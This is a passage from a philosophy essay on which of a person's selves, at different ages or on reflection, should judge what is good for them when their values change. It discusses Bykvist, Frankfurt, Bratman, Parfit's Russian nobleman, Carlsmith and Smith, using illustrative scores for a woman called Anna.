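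Concurrentism gives each of Anna's selves authority over its own time only. On Choo's view, Anna at 70 can also benefit or suffer from what happened in her youth, but Anna at 20 has no say over her old age once her desires about it have lapsed. Her oldest self would therefore have the most authority.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that the diagonal seems right only because we misinterpret the numbers that are off it. A young man who loves grapes may know that he will dislike them when he is old. If we ask him to rate having grapes in old age, he probably imagines eating them now and doesn't care whether he gets them when he is old, so ignoring his answer is harmless. But if he really does care what happens to him in old age, Moreno thinks it is arbitrary to leave that concern out when judging how well off he is at the time he has it.

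Moreno therefore separates how well off someone is during a period from how good the period is for them. The first is the sum of all the attitudes they hold during the period, and the second is the sum of the attitudes they hold towards it at any time. Suppose a young self scores youth −2 and old age 2, and the old self scores them −4 and 4. If each self scores only its own period, life improves from −2 to 4. On Moreno's account, the person is equally well off at both ages, because the young self's hope offsets a bad youth and the old self's bad memories offset a good old age. Old age is still the better period for them, at 6 against −6 for youth.

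Moreno seems right that a concern for distant years can be as real as any other. But Bykvist agrees that such concerns matter to the life as a whole, so the two disagree mainly about which years they should count toward. On either view, Anna still has to weigh what she wants at 20 for her old age against what she wants when she is old.

### Regret and approval

In a comment on Bykvist's 2006 article, McKerlie suggested that a life goes worse if the person regrets not having led another. Someone might be satisfied with their career yet deeply regret never having written the book that would have expressed their best ideas. Bykvist replies that the scores on the diagonal already represent attitudes to a life as a whole, including regret, so subtracting more for regret is redundant and could give strange results. Suppose a woman would love her life, scoring it at 20, but would prefer a blissful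 alternative she would score at 100. Subtracting the difference of 80 gives a life she loves a score of −60. The alternative need not even be one she could have led.

McKerlie (2007), in *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, rejects three rules for decisions that affect a time when the person will have different values: taking both sets of values into account, going by present values, and judging each future time by the values the person will hold then. He thinks all three come from a mistaken search for a uniquely rational attitude towards time itself. His alternative is based on well-being, which he thinks is greater when people approve of how their life is going or respond positively to it.

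In *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’* (2007), Bykvist agrees with most of this, especially the criticisms of the prudential view and the present-aim theory, and concedes that his own theory faces some of the difficulties McKerlie raises. The two positions are close, since both take into account how a person responds to their life while living it. But McKerlie's condition, as stated, makes approval something that adds to well-being while allowing other things to add to it too, which turns out to be useful.

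### A person made content with little

Suppose a treatment could reshape Anna so that a small room, regular meals and television delighted her. These scores are made up:

| Self doing the judging | Ordinary life | Narrow life |
|---|---|---|
| Anna without the treatment | 6 | −5 |
| Anna after the treatment | 2 | 9 |

On the diagonal the narrow life wins by 9 to 6, so Anna should take the treatment. We can split that three-point advantage into two steps. In the first, Anna's life changes and the judge stays the same, which takes the score from 6 to −5. In the second, the life stays the same and the judge changes, which takes it from −5 to 9:

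9 − 6 = (−5 − 6) + (9 − (−5)) = −11 + 14

All the gain comes from changing who judges the life. On the diagonal, where each life is scored by the self who lives it, making a life better and making its owner easier to please count as equally good ways of raising the score.

Bykvist's own case has the same structure. The self who leads A rates B 2 points lower than A, and the self who leads B rates B 8 points higher than the first self does. Both selves think A is the better life, but B wins because the self who leads it rates everything more favourably. This seems harmless when the lives are just labelled A and B, but much less so when we imagine what B might be.

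A defender can accept the result. After the treatment Anna loves her life, and we could call her badly off only by using the values of a woman who no longer exists. Whoever pressed the treatment on her may have wronged her, but that is separate from how well her life is going now. This view is sensible once the treatment is over but hard to accept beforehand, because it implies that Anna has good reason to undergo the treatment, and that parents who could raise a child to want almost nothing would benefit the child by doing so.

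Questioning whether the contentment is real won't help. Heathwood suggests that a desire theory could count only what truly appeals to a person, which may exclude an addict's craving. But the narrow life does appeal to Anna after the treatment. Counting only the desires she wants to have doesn't exclude it either, since a thorough treatment would also make her want her new tastes. That rule would also ignore the desires of animals and unreflective people, who have no desires about their desires.

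A better reply appeals to goods other than contentment. Bykvist restricts his 2007 conclusion to lives that are equally desirable objectively, and in 2022 he says that a theory combining attitudes with objective value has much in its favor. McKerlie's condition can also be combined with such goods. The narrow life might then be judged worse because it lacks friendship or knowledge. But this standard doesn't come from any of Anna's selves, so theorists who think idealized attitudes create value can't use it, and those theorists most need to know which self to start from.

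### Which changes of value may count

The remaining option is to restrict how the later attitude may have come about. Bykvist assumes that all the attitudes in his grids are equally informed, rational and autonomous, so he could say that his theory doesn't cover the treatment because the attitude it produces isn't autonomous, but we would then need to know what makes an attitude autonomous.

It can't exclude every change that the person didn't reason their way into, or it would disqualify many of the changes that come with migration, parenthood and getting older. Full information isn't enough either. After the treatment, Anna could learn exactly what was done to her and what she gave up, and still be grateful.

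We could require that the earlier self approves of the change. That rules out the treatment if Anna at 20 would refuse it. But she might also refuse the slow drift towards security, and then her values at 20 would govern her old age, as they do on the present-self view. We could require the later self's approval, but the treatment produces that too. Or we could ask Anna at some other age, but then we would have to explain why that age is the right one. The diagonal therefore faces its own version of the regress, because it gives each self authority over its own life or period but needs some self to decide which of the others qualify.

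A standard that needs nobody's endorsement, such as the absence of deception and coercion, would stop the regress. Most people would accept those two conditions, but the conditions don't exclude a treatment that Anna knowingly chose. People also disagree about harder cases, such as when a convert says she has found the truth and her old friends say she was brainwashed.

Even with a good test, if the reshaped Anna's attitudes don't count, someone else has to judge the life she is leading. Her earlier self would score it at −5, and a carer who went by that score would treat every pleasure in her day as worthless. A contented patient with dementia raises a similar problem, though no one designed the contentment. One compromise is to give the reshaped Anna's attitudes partial weight. At half weight, her 9 becomes 4.5, which puts the ordinary life ahead, and at two-thirds the two lives tie at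 6. But someone has to choose the fraction, and Anna at 20 might choose zero, while after the treatment she would probably insist on one.

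## Starting from the self the person would choose on reflection

Another option is to let the person choose, on reflection, which self the idealization starts from. This could be a past, present or future self, or one they only hope to become. People already favour some of their selves over others. Someone who insults a friend in an argument may ring the next day to say they didn't mean it, and someone who has slept badly may put off a decision until they trust their judgement again.

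A person also finds it harder to dismiss the judgment of an ideal observer they chose themselves. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thought that someone could coherently answer "So what?" on learning that an ideal observer disagreed with them. That answer would be odd if they had chosen the observer.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of how people take sides within themselves. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he compared two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. This is a higher-order desire, a desire about which of his desires should lead him to act, and through it he sides with one part of himself against another. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may also have conflicting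 desires, but he doesn't care which of them he acts on.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his idea also applies to desires a person has at different times. The man who apologizes the day after the argument has a desire about the desires he had during it, and he disowns those earlier desires.

A higher-order desire is still a desire, so we can ask whether the person endorses it, and whether they endorse that endorsement. Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment ends the series. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, recounts that Gary Watson called this arbitrary in 1975, and that Frankfurt later admitted his notion of commitment was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt then compared commitment to checking a sum, where people who are confident that further checks would give the same answer can stop without being arbitrary. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's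 repairs deal with the regress but doubts they explain what makes someone a person.

Reflection settles what a person values only at one time. Anna can be wholly satisfied with her love of independence at 20, and with her love of security at 70, and see no need to check further at either age. Unlike two different totals for the same sum, this disagreement doesn't have to mean that she made a mistake at either age.

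### Giang's wish to be less serious

In Pettigrew's example, Giang values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. His friend Gail seems to him to get the balance right, and he is sure that if he spent more time with her, his values would gradually come to match hers. If Giang could choose his judge, he would choose someone more like Gail.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to a general rule for such cases, which is that people whose values may change should defer to the values they would most like to have. One of Pettigrew's two objections is that higher-order desires change too. A woman may prefer to be child-free and be glad of that preference, then have a child and be glad that she now prefers being a parent. Someone else might always want the preference they lack, so that they wish they wanted children until they have them and then wish they didn't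 want them. We could consult their desires about these wishes, but those may change as well, and few people have many desires of this kind. Pettigrew gives the example of a man who wishes he preferred Handel to *The X Factor* and hates himself for the snobbery of that wish.

His other objection is that higher-order desires don't automatically take priority over other desires. If I believe that the temperature is below 15°C but deny that it is below 30°C, I have to give up one of these opinions, but it could be either. Giang could likewise end his conflict by becoming less serious or by giving up the wish to be less serious. Perhaps he is right about seriousness and merely envies Gail her friends. Pettigrew grants that reflection may help people whose preferences are irrational, for example because they are circular. But when someone's values are already rational, he asks whether we should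 judge the improvement by the old values or the new ones.

Rosati objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are already among their motivations. That seems right about Giang, whose admiration for Gail certainly moves him. But this reply makes his ideal one motivation among several, and he still needs a reason to let it decide when they conflict.

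The word "slightly" raises a further difficulty. Suppose we measure Giang's seriousness from 0 to 100, and he is at 100 but would like to be at 90. Once at 90, he might be content and stop. But he might still want to be a tenth less serious than he is, which would take him to 81, then to about 73, and after twenty steps to about 12. Each Giang approves of the next, yet the first wanted to give up only a little seriousness and would be appalled by how unserious the last one is.

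A reader commenting on *On the limits of idealized values* suggests idealizing in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. This is sensible as a rule of thumb, which is all the reader intends it to be. But Giang can approve of every step and still disapprove of where they lead. We could require the first Giang to approve of the last one, but that would give the present self a veto.

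### Where a planner stands

Planning connects a person's earlier and later selves, which desires about desires need not do. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, takes from Frankfurt the idea that people govern themselves when they act from where they stand on an issue. He adds that where they stand includes their plans and general policies, which link one time to another. Someone who expects to be rushed at an evening interview might decide that afternoon how to answer certain questions and work out some of the details, then fill in the rest and follow through in the evening. The afternoon intention refers forward to the evening one, which refers back to it, much as the intentions of two people carrying a sofa together refer to each other.

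Bratman describes this as acting "together" with oneself. He rejects the idea that earlier and later selves make a bargain, because the earlier self is gone by the time the later one acts and can't respond if the later one breaks it. He also distinguishes self-governance from successful self-management. Ulysses gets safely past the Sirens by having himself tied to the mast, but this prevents him from governing his own actions while they sing.

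On this account we might prefer the self whose plans fit with those before and after it. This works well for excluding the angry self, because anger usually passes without leaving a plan that the person carries out. It helps less when someone's considered plans change. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French, and who can't compare the values on each side. Suppose he decides to stay, then thinks again and decides to fight. He acts on something he values both times, but Bratman thinks he governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

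If he had first decided to fight, the same reasoning would have favoured fighting. The result depends on which option he chose first, which is reasonable when he is wondering whether to reopen a settled question but doesn't settle whether a son's values or a soldier's should set the standard for his good. Bratman allows for continuity at a more general level, as when a law student switches from criminal law to tort but still intends to get the degree. Anna might likewise keep a lifelong plan to live well, but she would carry it out through independence at 20 and through security at 70.

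*Choosing to be changed* applies a related idea to choices that may change a person in ways they can't foresee. Julia, an English doctor, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what it would be like or how it would change her. But if on reflection she identifies with being a doctor and helping people in need, that gives her a good reason to go, whatever the experience turns out to be like. This is good advice for Julia before she leaves. But if she comes home wanting nothing more to do with medicine, she will endorse a different identity on reflection, and we will have to decide whether her reflection before or after the trip counts.

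### The promise to the young nobleman

Parfit's Russian nobleman signed away his future estates and made his wife promise never to let him revoke the document. He openly chose his younger self as the judge, telling her that his ideals were essential to him and that if he lost them, she should think he had ceased to exist.

Whether she should go along with this depends partly on when people can release others from promises. If a smoker makes a friend promise to refuse him cigarettes, the friend may keep refusing when he begs, because addiction clouds his judgement. But Parfit (1984) supposes that nothing clouds the older nobleman's judgement, and most of us think that people of sound mind can always release others from promises made to them. The young man's instruction to ignore later instructions doesn't change this. If a general tells his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later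 order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

Parfit thinks the wife can still consider herself bound by her promise if she believes she made it to a different person, the young man she loved, who is now gone. Her promise is then like one made to a friend who has since died, and nobody alive can release her from it.

When Parfit first published the case, in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the young nobleman asked his wife to regard the older man "only as his later self". In Parfit's 1984 version, the phrase is "his corrupted later self". Adding "corrupted" takes the young man's view for granted, since the two selves disagree about whether losing his socialism was corruption. Noggle's theory has a similar difficulty. He bases a person's good on the central concerns that make them who they are, and the nobleman has one set of these at 25 and may have another at 50.

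Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's reasoning against the young man. If the older man is a different self who can't cancel a promise made to the younger, then the younger self can't make commitments for the older one either, and he had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, and may no longer be the self who promised. If her husband's change of ideals counts as his death, she is his widow rather than the wife whose consent the document requires. Beck also considers a milder view on which selves fade gradually, so that the wife keeps some of her obligation but the husband keeps some of his right to release her.

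Beck's first point is about promises, but it applies equally to choosing a judge. If the older nobleman is a different person, the young man is deciding what counts as good for someone else. If they are the same person, the older man has as much right to choose the judge as the younger. Psychiatric patients sometimes write self-binding directives for a similar purpose, but like the smoker, they can often appeal to clouded judgement.

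### Actual or idealized attitudes

In all these cases, the person's own attitudes determine who the judge is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" gives people's wishes about themselves a similar role. Carlsmith argues that this approach fails whether the attitudes are the ones the person actually has or the ones they would have after idealization.

A person's actual attitudes may conflict. They may be torn between trusting their intuitions and trusting tidy principles, and there may be no single self they wish they were. Carlsmith compares telling them to settle this by the best procedure to telling a group that is divided over how to vote to vote on it using the best system. Their choice of judge may also depend on the weather, what they had for breakfast, or the order in which they read certain books. If we ask which of these situations best represents them, their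 answer may depend on the same things. The studies described earlier make this more plausible, since many people reversed a moral judgement within a week, although those judgements were about dilemmas and not about whom to trust.

Another problem is that the person's actual attitudes could never be mistaken about the judge. The judge would correct their other attitudes, but nobody could correct the choice of judge. Yet people do seem to make such mistakes. Someone might trust a way of thinking that fixes their beliefs early and leaves them permanently ignorant. And when people learn that a method they trust would make them give up something they cherish, they may reasonably start to doubt the method.

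If idealized attitudes determine the judge instead, we have to know which idealization to use. Answering "the one you would choose if you were idealized" raises the same question again. We could try to escape this circle by accepting any procedure that would be chosen by the self it produces. But a great many procedures would pass this test, and Carlsmith calls such self-ratification "too cheap". If I brainwash you into caring only about paperclips, you may well be glad I did. The treatment that made Anna content with little would also pass.

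Carlsmith also tries a mixture, in which idealized selves check the steps that a person's actual attitudes recommend. For example, ten copies of the person might think for a thousand years, taking no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. But a hundred copies could check more thoroughly, as could copies with a billion years to think, and whatever limit we set, no one checks the last group of checkers.

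Rosati's *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) offers a more modest mixture. She holds that something can be good for a person only if it passes two tests. First, the person would care about it, on behalf of their actual self, if they were in certain improved conditions. Second, the person would care about what they would want in those improved conditions when they are in ordinary good conditions, meaning awake, calm, thinking rationally and not overlooking readily available information. So a fully informed self has authority only if the person, in ordinary good conditions, would care what that self wanted for them.

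This excludes most brainwashing, because on a good day few people care what they would want after being brainwashed. The checking can also stop there, since people already trust themselves to think about what to care about in these conditions. But on a good day at 20, Anna may care what she would want after years of travel and risk, while on a good day at 70 she may care what she would want after long, quiet thought. Rosati's second test can therefore admit different judges at different ages. Since both tests only rule judges out, we can't use them to choose among those that remain.

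### A map of trust

To state the regress exactly, let T(s) be the self that s, one of Anna's selves, would choose as her judge. A self is stable if it chooses itself, so that T(s) = s. To look for Anna's judge, we start from any of her selves, move to the self it would choose, and repeat until we reach a stable self.

| Anna at 20 trusts | Anna at 45 trusts | Anna at 70 trusts | Stable selves |
|---|---|---|---|
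| 45 | 70 | 20 | None |
| 20 | 45 | 70 | 20, 45 and 70 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

In the top row, Anna at 20 admires the experience she will have at 45, at 45 she looks forward to the wisdom of 70, and at 70 she thinks she saw things most clearly at 20, so the search never ends. With a finite number of selves, the search must either reach a stable one or loop, because it eventually runs out of new selves.

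In the middle row, every self is stable, so the search ends where it began. The same is true of a man who trusts his anger while angry and his calm while calm. In the bottom row, the search leads to Anna at 45 from every starting point.

Having exactly one stable self does not guarantee that result. If Anna at 45 trusted herself while her selves at 20 and 70 trusted each other, Anna at 45 would be the only stable self, but a search that began at 20 or 70 would never reach her. Following a chain also assumes that anyone who trusts a person's judgement also trusts that person's choice of judge. But a patient can trust her doctor about medicine without trusting the doctor's choice of lawyer. Similarly, Anna at 20 might trust Anna at 45, who trusts Anna at 70, and still distrust Anna at 70.

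The bottom row avoids this problem because every self directly chooses Anna at 45. This shows that the regress can stop and that none of the three selves would object to the choice of judge. But Anna at 45 may still judge badly, since all three might share a prejudice in favour of middle age. Their agreement also doesn't explain why a judge they all trust should have authority over what is good for Anna. A theorist who thinks that idealized attitudes create value would have to add that as a separate principle. The result also depends on which selves we include. If we add the Anna who has had the treatment, and she trusts herself, there are two stable selves again.

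A person may also stop trusting another of her selves once she learns its verdict. Anna prefers independence at 20 and security at 45. At 20 she may have trusted her older self for her experience, without expecting her to choose security. When she finds out, she can accept the advice or stop trusting her older self. We therefore have to say whether T records whom she trusts before or after she knows the verdicts, so we again have to choose between actual and idealized attitudes.

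### When several selves trust the same one

The agreement in the bottom row is still some evidence. If some things are good for Anna whatever she thinks of them, her selves' shared trust in 45 is a reason to think that she notices such things well at that age. The support from 20 and 70 counts for more than her trust in herself at 45, since neither of them is choosing herself.

If Anna at 20 and Anna at 70 both choose Anna at 45, their agreement counts for more when their reasons differ. Anna at 20 might expect to have learned from jobs and friendships by 45, while Anna at 70 might remember thinking faster at that age. If both are repeating a saying about life beginning at forty, the second opinion adds little to the first. The two opinions aren't fully independent in any case, because Anna at 70 got many of her views from Anna at 45.

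If idealized attitudes create value, agreement among a person's selves can't be evidence of anything beyond those attitudes. It can still show that Anna's trust in a particular self doesn't come from one mood or stage of life, which partly answers the worry about breakfast. Carlsmith also thinks that partial agreement among idealized selves could rule out some options. But agreement can't help people like the nobleman, whose selves disagree about whom to trust.

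### Choosing a self as making one

Carlsmith prefers the other reply, that choosing a self is partly a way of making one. People who keep asking which further self would approve of their choice are looking for a standard to obey, and they won't find one if none exists until they commit themselves. Carlsmith mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to.

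Idealized selves can then serve as advisers. Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives vividly, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts it a great deal, but his trust fades as he imagines it copying and altering itself and building a civilization he couldn't understand. He thinks that at some point, whether to follow it would be something for him to decide rather than discover.

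This describes Giang well. He is helping to form the values he will later judge by when he spends his evenings with Gail. There may be no fact beforehand about whether the more relaxed man is the real Giang. It also explains why Sartre's young man might have reason to keep to his decision. When he chooses to stay with his mother, he begins to make himself a certain kind of son, and changing his mind would undo that.

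Carlsmith had objected to relying on actual attitudes because they couldn't be mistaken, but a choice that creates its own standard can't be mistaken by that standard either. He accepts that such choices would be infallible in a sense. He also admits that he hasn't worked out how they differ from arbitrary picking, though he notes that people aren't indifferent between the options the way they are between two identical tins of soup.

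The choice also happens at a particular time, and Carlsmith says it falls to him "now". His view is therefore close to the one that starts from the present self, except that he doesn't think the present self has to accept what it would want after idealization. This view gives little help to people who act on someone else's behalf. A trustee can find out what Anna has chosen but can't choose for her, and she may choose differently later. The nobleman was making himself when he signed the document and is doing so again when he asks his wife to tear it up, so she still has to decide whether to obey the younger man or the older one.

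## Whether the choice of moment can be avoided or settled

If Anna's selves at 20, 45 and 70 would all want the same things after idealization, we wouldn't have to choose between them. If they wouldn't, we could act only on the points where they agree, say what is good for her relative to each age without giving an overall answer, or just pick one age.

### What better information should remove

Some disagreements between a person's selves at different ages should disappear once all of them have the facts. At 20 Anna may believe that people with steady jobs are always bored, and at 70 she may believe that freelancers always end up poor. Full information would correct both beliefs, and any preference that depended on them should change too. It would also fill gaps in her memory. If Anna at 70 rates her independent years low because she remembers the unpaid bills but has forgotten the friends,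 a complete record would remind her of the friends.

Information should undo some effects of mood but not others. Low spirits can make someone underestimate their chances of finding another job, for instance, and information should correct that belief. But a mood can also change how much something matters to a person who has the facts right, as with the grieving woman who thought her career worthless. So of the three sources of variation described earlier, measurement error should vanish, the effects of passing states should partly vanish, and lasting change should vanish only where it depended on a mistake.

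Differences that come from a fundamental change in values are harder to remove, because new facts didn't produce the change. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith points out that followers of Hume shouldn't have expected full information to help much here. If we can't work out what to want for its own sake from the few facts we know now, we can't work it out from all of them. Such differences might still disappear, for example if Anna drifted into loving security but stopped loving it after vividly imagining other lives. But learning can also make people differ more, as when the same account of a shipwreck makes one reader bolder and another more careful.

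### Smith's claim that rational agents would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith defended a much broader convergence, among all fully rational agents rather than only one person's selves. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) reads the book as claiming that nobody has a reason to do anything unless fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. If all fully rational agents would converge, Anna's selves would agree as well, because each of them, once idealized, is a fully rational agent.

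Smith's fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberates correctly, is not depressed or apathetic, and tries to make her desires coherent and justified. These conditions don't specify what she will end up wanting. Sobel notes that a definition requiring certain conclusions would guarantee agreement but make it far less interesting.

Smith wanted convergence because he thought that reasons can't be arbitrary. In a 1989 symposium with Lewis, he had already contrasted loving a city with caring about justice. Leningrad's defenders during the siege could admit that they would have loved Berlin if they had grown up there, and still love Leningrad. Someone who fights for justice can't regard their commitment in the same way. If caring about justice is only a matter of upbringing, a person who cares only for himself has made no mistake, and disapproving of him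 is as absurd as disapproving of a Berliner for loving Berlin. Smith didn't claim to have found principles that bind every rational creature, and he allowed that there may be none. In that case, we would have to say that all judgements of moral rightness are false, or revise our idea of rightness.

Anna's love of independence looks more like love of Leningrad than like concern for justice. She can admit that she loves independence because she is 20, expect to stop loving it, and still love it now. It would also be odd for Anna at 70 to disapprove of her younger self for wanting to be free. So even if Smith's argument is right about justice, it may give us no reason to expect Anna's younger and older selves to agree about how to live.

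Sobel doubts the argument from arbitrariness. His preference for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose chocolate, even though he could rationally lack that preference, and he sees nothing confused in saying the same of his projects and commitments. He also objects that, on Smith's view, someone who deliberates perfectly and then learns that other rational agents have reached different desires has no reasons at all.

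Smith, who prefers beer to wine, treats such tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so beer drinkers and wine drinkers can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Anna's three selves might likewise agree that she should live independently while she loves independence and securely once she loves security. Sobel replies with the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he someday comes to want to be. For full convergence, rational agents would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also agree in their ideals, including personal ideals that nobody thinks binding on others. For example, some people want to dress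 fashionably even in a future where they have stopped caring about it, while others would happily let the wish go.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives up his original argument. He recalls adding the convergence requirement because a set of desires can be general, coherent and unified but still idiosyncratic. He now thinks this route "leads to a dead end", and he looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent. His original theory would not have helped Anna much anyway. Outside morality, he expected rational agents to share only variations on a desire to satisfy whatever intrinsic desires they have. All three Annas could share that desire and still not know whether it refers to the desires she has at 20 or at 70.

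### Knowing that one's desires will change

One person's selves might agree more easily if each knew how her attitudes were going to change. Bykvist considers a bachelor who wants to marry. If he learned that he would not favour being married once he had married, he might ask what the point would be and lose interest. His unmarried and married selves would then agree.

Bykvist accepts that this works when a desire is conditional on its own persistence, as the boy's wish to ride a roller coaster at fifty probably was. But ideals typically aren't conditional. A man who believes that marriage is sacred doesn't believe that it stays sacred only as long as he is pleased with it. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy. Learning that such a future is coming would give him no reason to drop the desire, though it might give him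 one to take precautions.

Anna could respond either way. If at 20 she values freedom because she enjoys it, learning that she will prefer security at 70 should lead her to plan for both. If she thinks that people who spend their lives buying safety have wasted them, she should take the same news as a warning. We can't learn which response is more common from the long-running surveys of values, because they don't include a question about whether people would still want a value to guide them after they had stopped caring about it. Researchers could easily add one.

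A theorist could define ideal desires so that a person's selves at different times must agree. Suppose that Anna's ideal desires are those she would have if she knew every truth about value and cared only about what is objectively desirable. She would then have the same ideal desires at every moment, but Bykvist objects that they would be an "idle wheel", since her good would just be whatever is objectively desirable in her life. They couldn't even break ties between lives of equal objective value, because someone who cares only about that value would be indifferent between them.

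### Two rules for reflection

Whether different starting selves converge also depends on what reflection does to them. The following model uses made-up rules only to illustrate this. Let x be the weight Anna puts on independence, from 0 if she cares only about security to 1 if she cares only about independence. Each round of reflection replaces x with 0.5x + 0.3 under a levelling rule, or with 3x² − 2x³ under a sharpening rule.

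| Round | Levelling, from 0.9 | Levelling, from 0.2 | Sharpening, from 0.55 | Sharpening, from 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.400 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.389 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.575 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| 8 | 0.601 | 0.598 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The levelling rule halves the distance to 0.6 in every round, since (0.5x + 0.3) − 0.6 = 0.5(x − 0.6), so all starting points approach 0.6. Reflection might work like this if new evidence and argument gradually outweighed whatever the person began with.

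Under the sharpening rule, weights of exactly 0, 0.5 and 1 do not change, weights between 0.5 and 1 rise towards 1, and weights between 0 and 0.5 fall towards 0. Reflection might work like this in someone who resolves conflicts between aims by backing the stronger one, or who keeps choosing books that support the views they already lean towards.

Suppose that Anna's weight is 0.9 at 20 and 0.6 at 70. The difference is 0.3, but sharpening takes both weights to 1, so it doesn't matter which age we start from. Now suppose that at 45 her weight is 0.55 on a good day and 0.45 on a bad one. The difference is only 0.1, but sharpening takes the first weight to 1 and the second to 0. So we can't tell how much the choice of moment matters from how much a person's values vary. We also need to know whether the person is close to a tipping point. If they are, the small average effects of mood in the disgust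 experiments are not very reassuring.

The order of steps can matter too. One round of levelling takes the Anna of the bad day from 0.45 to 0.525, and sharpening then takes her to 1. If she starts with sharpening instead, she ends at 0.

Levelling makes the moment irrelevant because the final figure of 0.6 comes from the rule (0.3 ÷ 0.5) and not from Anna's starting weight. With 0.2 in place of 0.3, every self would end up at 0.4. If the designer of the procedure chose the 0.3, her selves converge only because the procedure has replaced her values with the designer's. A theorist who wants Anna's good to come from Anna should welcome convergence only if the 0.3 reflects something lasting about her, such as her temperament. Her selves would then agree with one another but not necessarily with anyone else's, which is less than Smith hoped for but enough to make her age unimportant.

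### Acting on what all the selves share

Even if a person's idealized selves disagree on some questions, they may have a lot in common. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and he is confident that none of the remotely plausible ones would want to torture cats. Doing these things would then be a mistake for him, even though no single self has the final say. He suggests that people who believe in idealization might tolerate the remaining indeterminacy. Baldness is indeterminate too, since nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes, but there really are bald people. And people who can't agree on the best voting procedure can still all reject one that makes everyone lose horribly.

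To see what this settles, we can add two more lives to Anna's original table, again with invented scores.

| Starting self | Independence | Security | Independence, then security | Drifting into debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at 20 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Anna at 45 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Anna at 70 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

All three selves rank debt last, so Anna should avoid it. They disagree about the other lives. Anna at 20 prefers pure independence to the mixed life, and Anna at 70 prefers pure security to it. A sensible friend might recommend the mixed life, which never scores below 6, but the selves don't unanimously prefer it. To justify that advice, we would have to weigh one self's loss against another's gain, as the whole-life account does.

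Unanimity avoids the circular rankings that Bykvist found in Dominance, which arose because each comparison consulted a different pair of selves. If we consult the same group every time, and everyone in it prefers A to B and B to C, then everyone prefers A to C. However, we have to decide who belongs to the group, and adding a self can reduce the agreement but never increase it. Carlsmith's phrase "remotely plausible" excludes selves who like eating bricks, but somebody has to judge which selves are plausible.

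Even selves idealized from a single moment could disagree widely. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) imagines a woman called Greenie who wants health, happiness, close relationships and interesting work, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a banker who invests in green technology, or an eco-terrorist who enjoys the intellectual challenge of planning attacks and the company of her fellow terrorists. Idealization removes some options by correcting mistaken desires, but it adds others, because people would love many things they have never tried. The terrorist despises the conservationist for her comfort, and the conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's zeal, though both developed from the same woman at the same time. If Horne is right, we could settle which moment to start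 from and still not know what is good for Greenie.

These selves agree mostly on very general things. Sobel distinguishes thick from thin agreement. Two people agree thickly if they both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud, and thinly if they both want to hear some music. Thin agreement can nearly always be found, since perhaps every rational agent wants to live a good life. Anyone who relies on overlap should therefore say beforehand how specific it has to be. Otherwise, they can answer every disagreement by describing the selves' aims more vaguely.

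Anna can still act on what her selves agree about. They all see the point of good health, an education and some savings, so she can safely protect these while her other values are unsettled. But some choices can't wait for her selves to agree. If she puts off deciding between independence and security, she will live one way or the other anyway, through habit or because other people have decided for her.

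Horne also considers letting all the ideal selves vote. Moderate options would probably beat extreme ones such as terrorism. Some voting rule might always give a clear result, but Horne doubts that people could work out the result when they needed it. Even someone who learned it might not feel drawn to the winning option, because the selves who voted for it may have had incompatible reasons.

### Good relative to a time

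Another option is to stop asking which life is better for Anna and say only that independence is better relative to Anna at 20, and security relative to Anna at 70. These statements are consistent, and nobody has to choose a judge to make them. Bykvist discusses the same move for a person's possible lives. He complains that it is incomplete, because we want to know what is good for the person "period", and he regards it as a last resort.

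He doesn't argue for this at length, and a defender could reply that he is asking for something that doesn't exist. When it is noon in London it is evening in Tokyo, and nobody asks what time it is independent of place. But people know which clock to use because they know where they are. A woman's decision at 20 about whether to pay into a pension will affect her life at 20 and at 70, and the relative statements leave open which statement she should act on.

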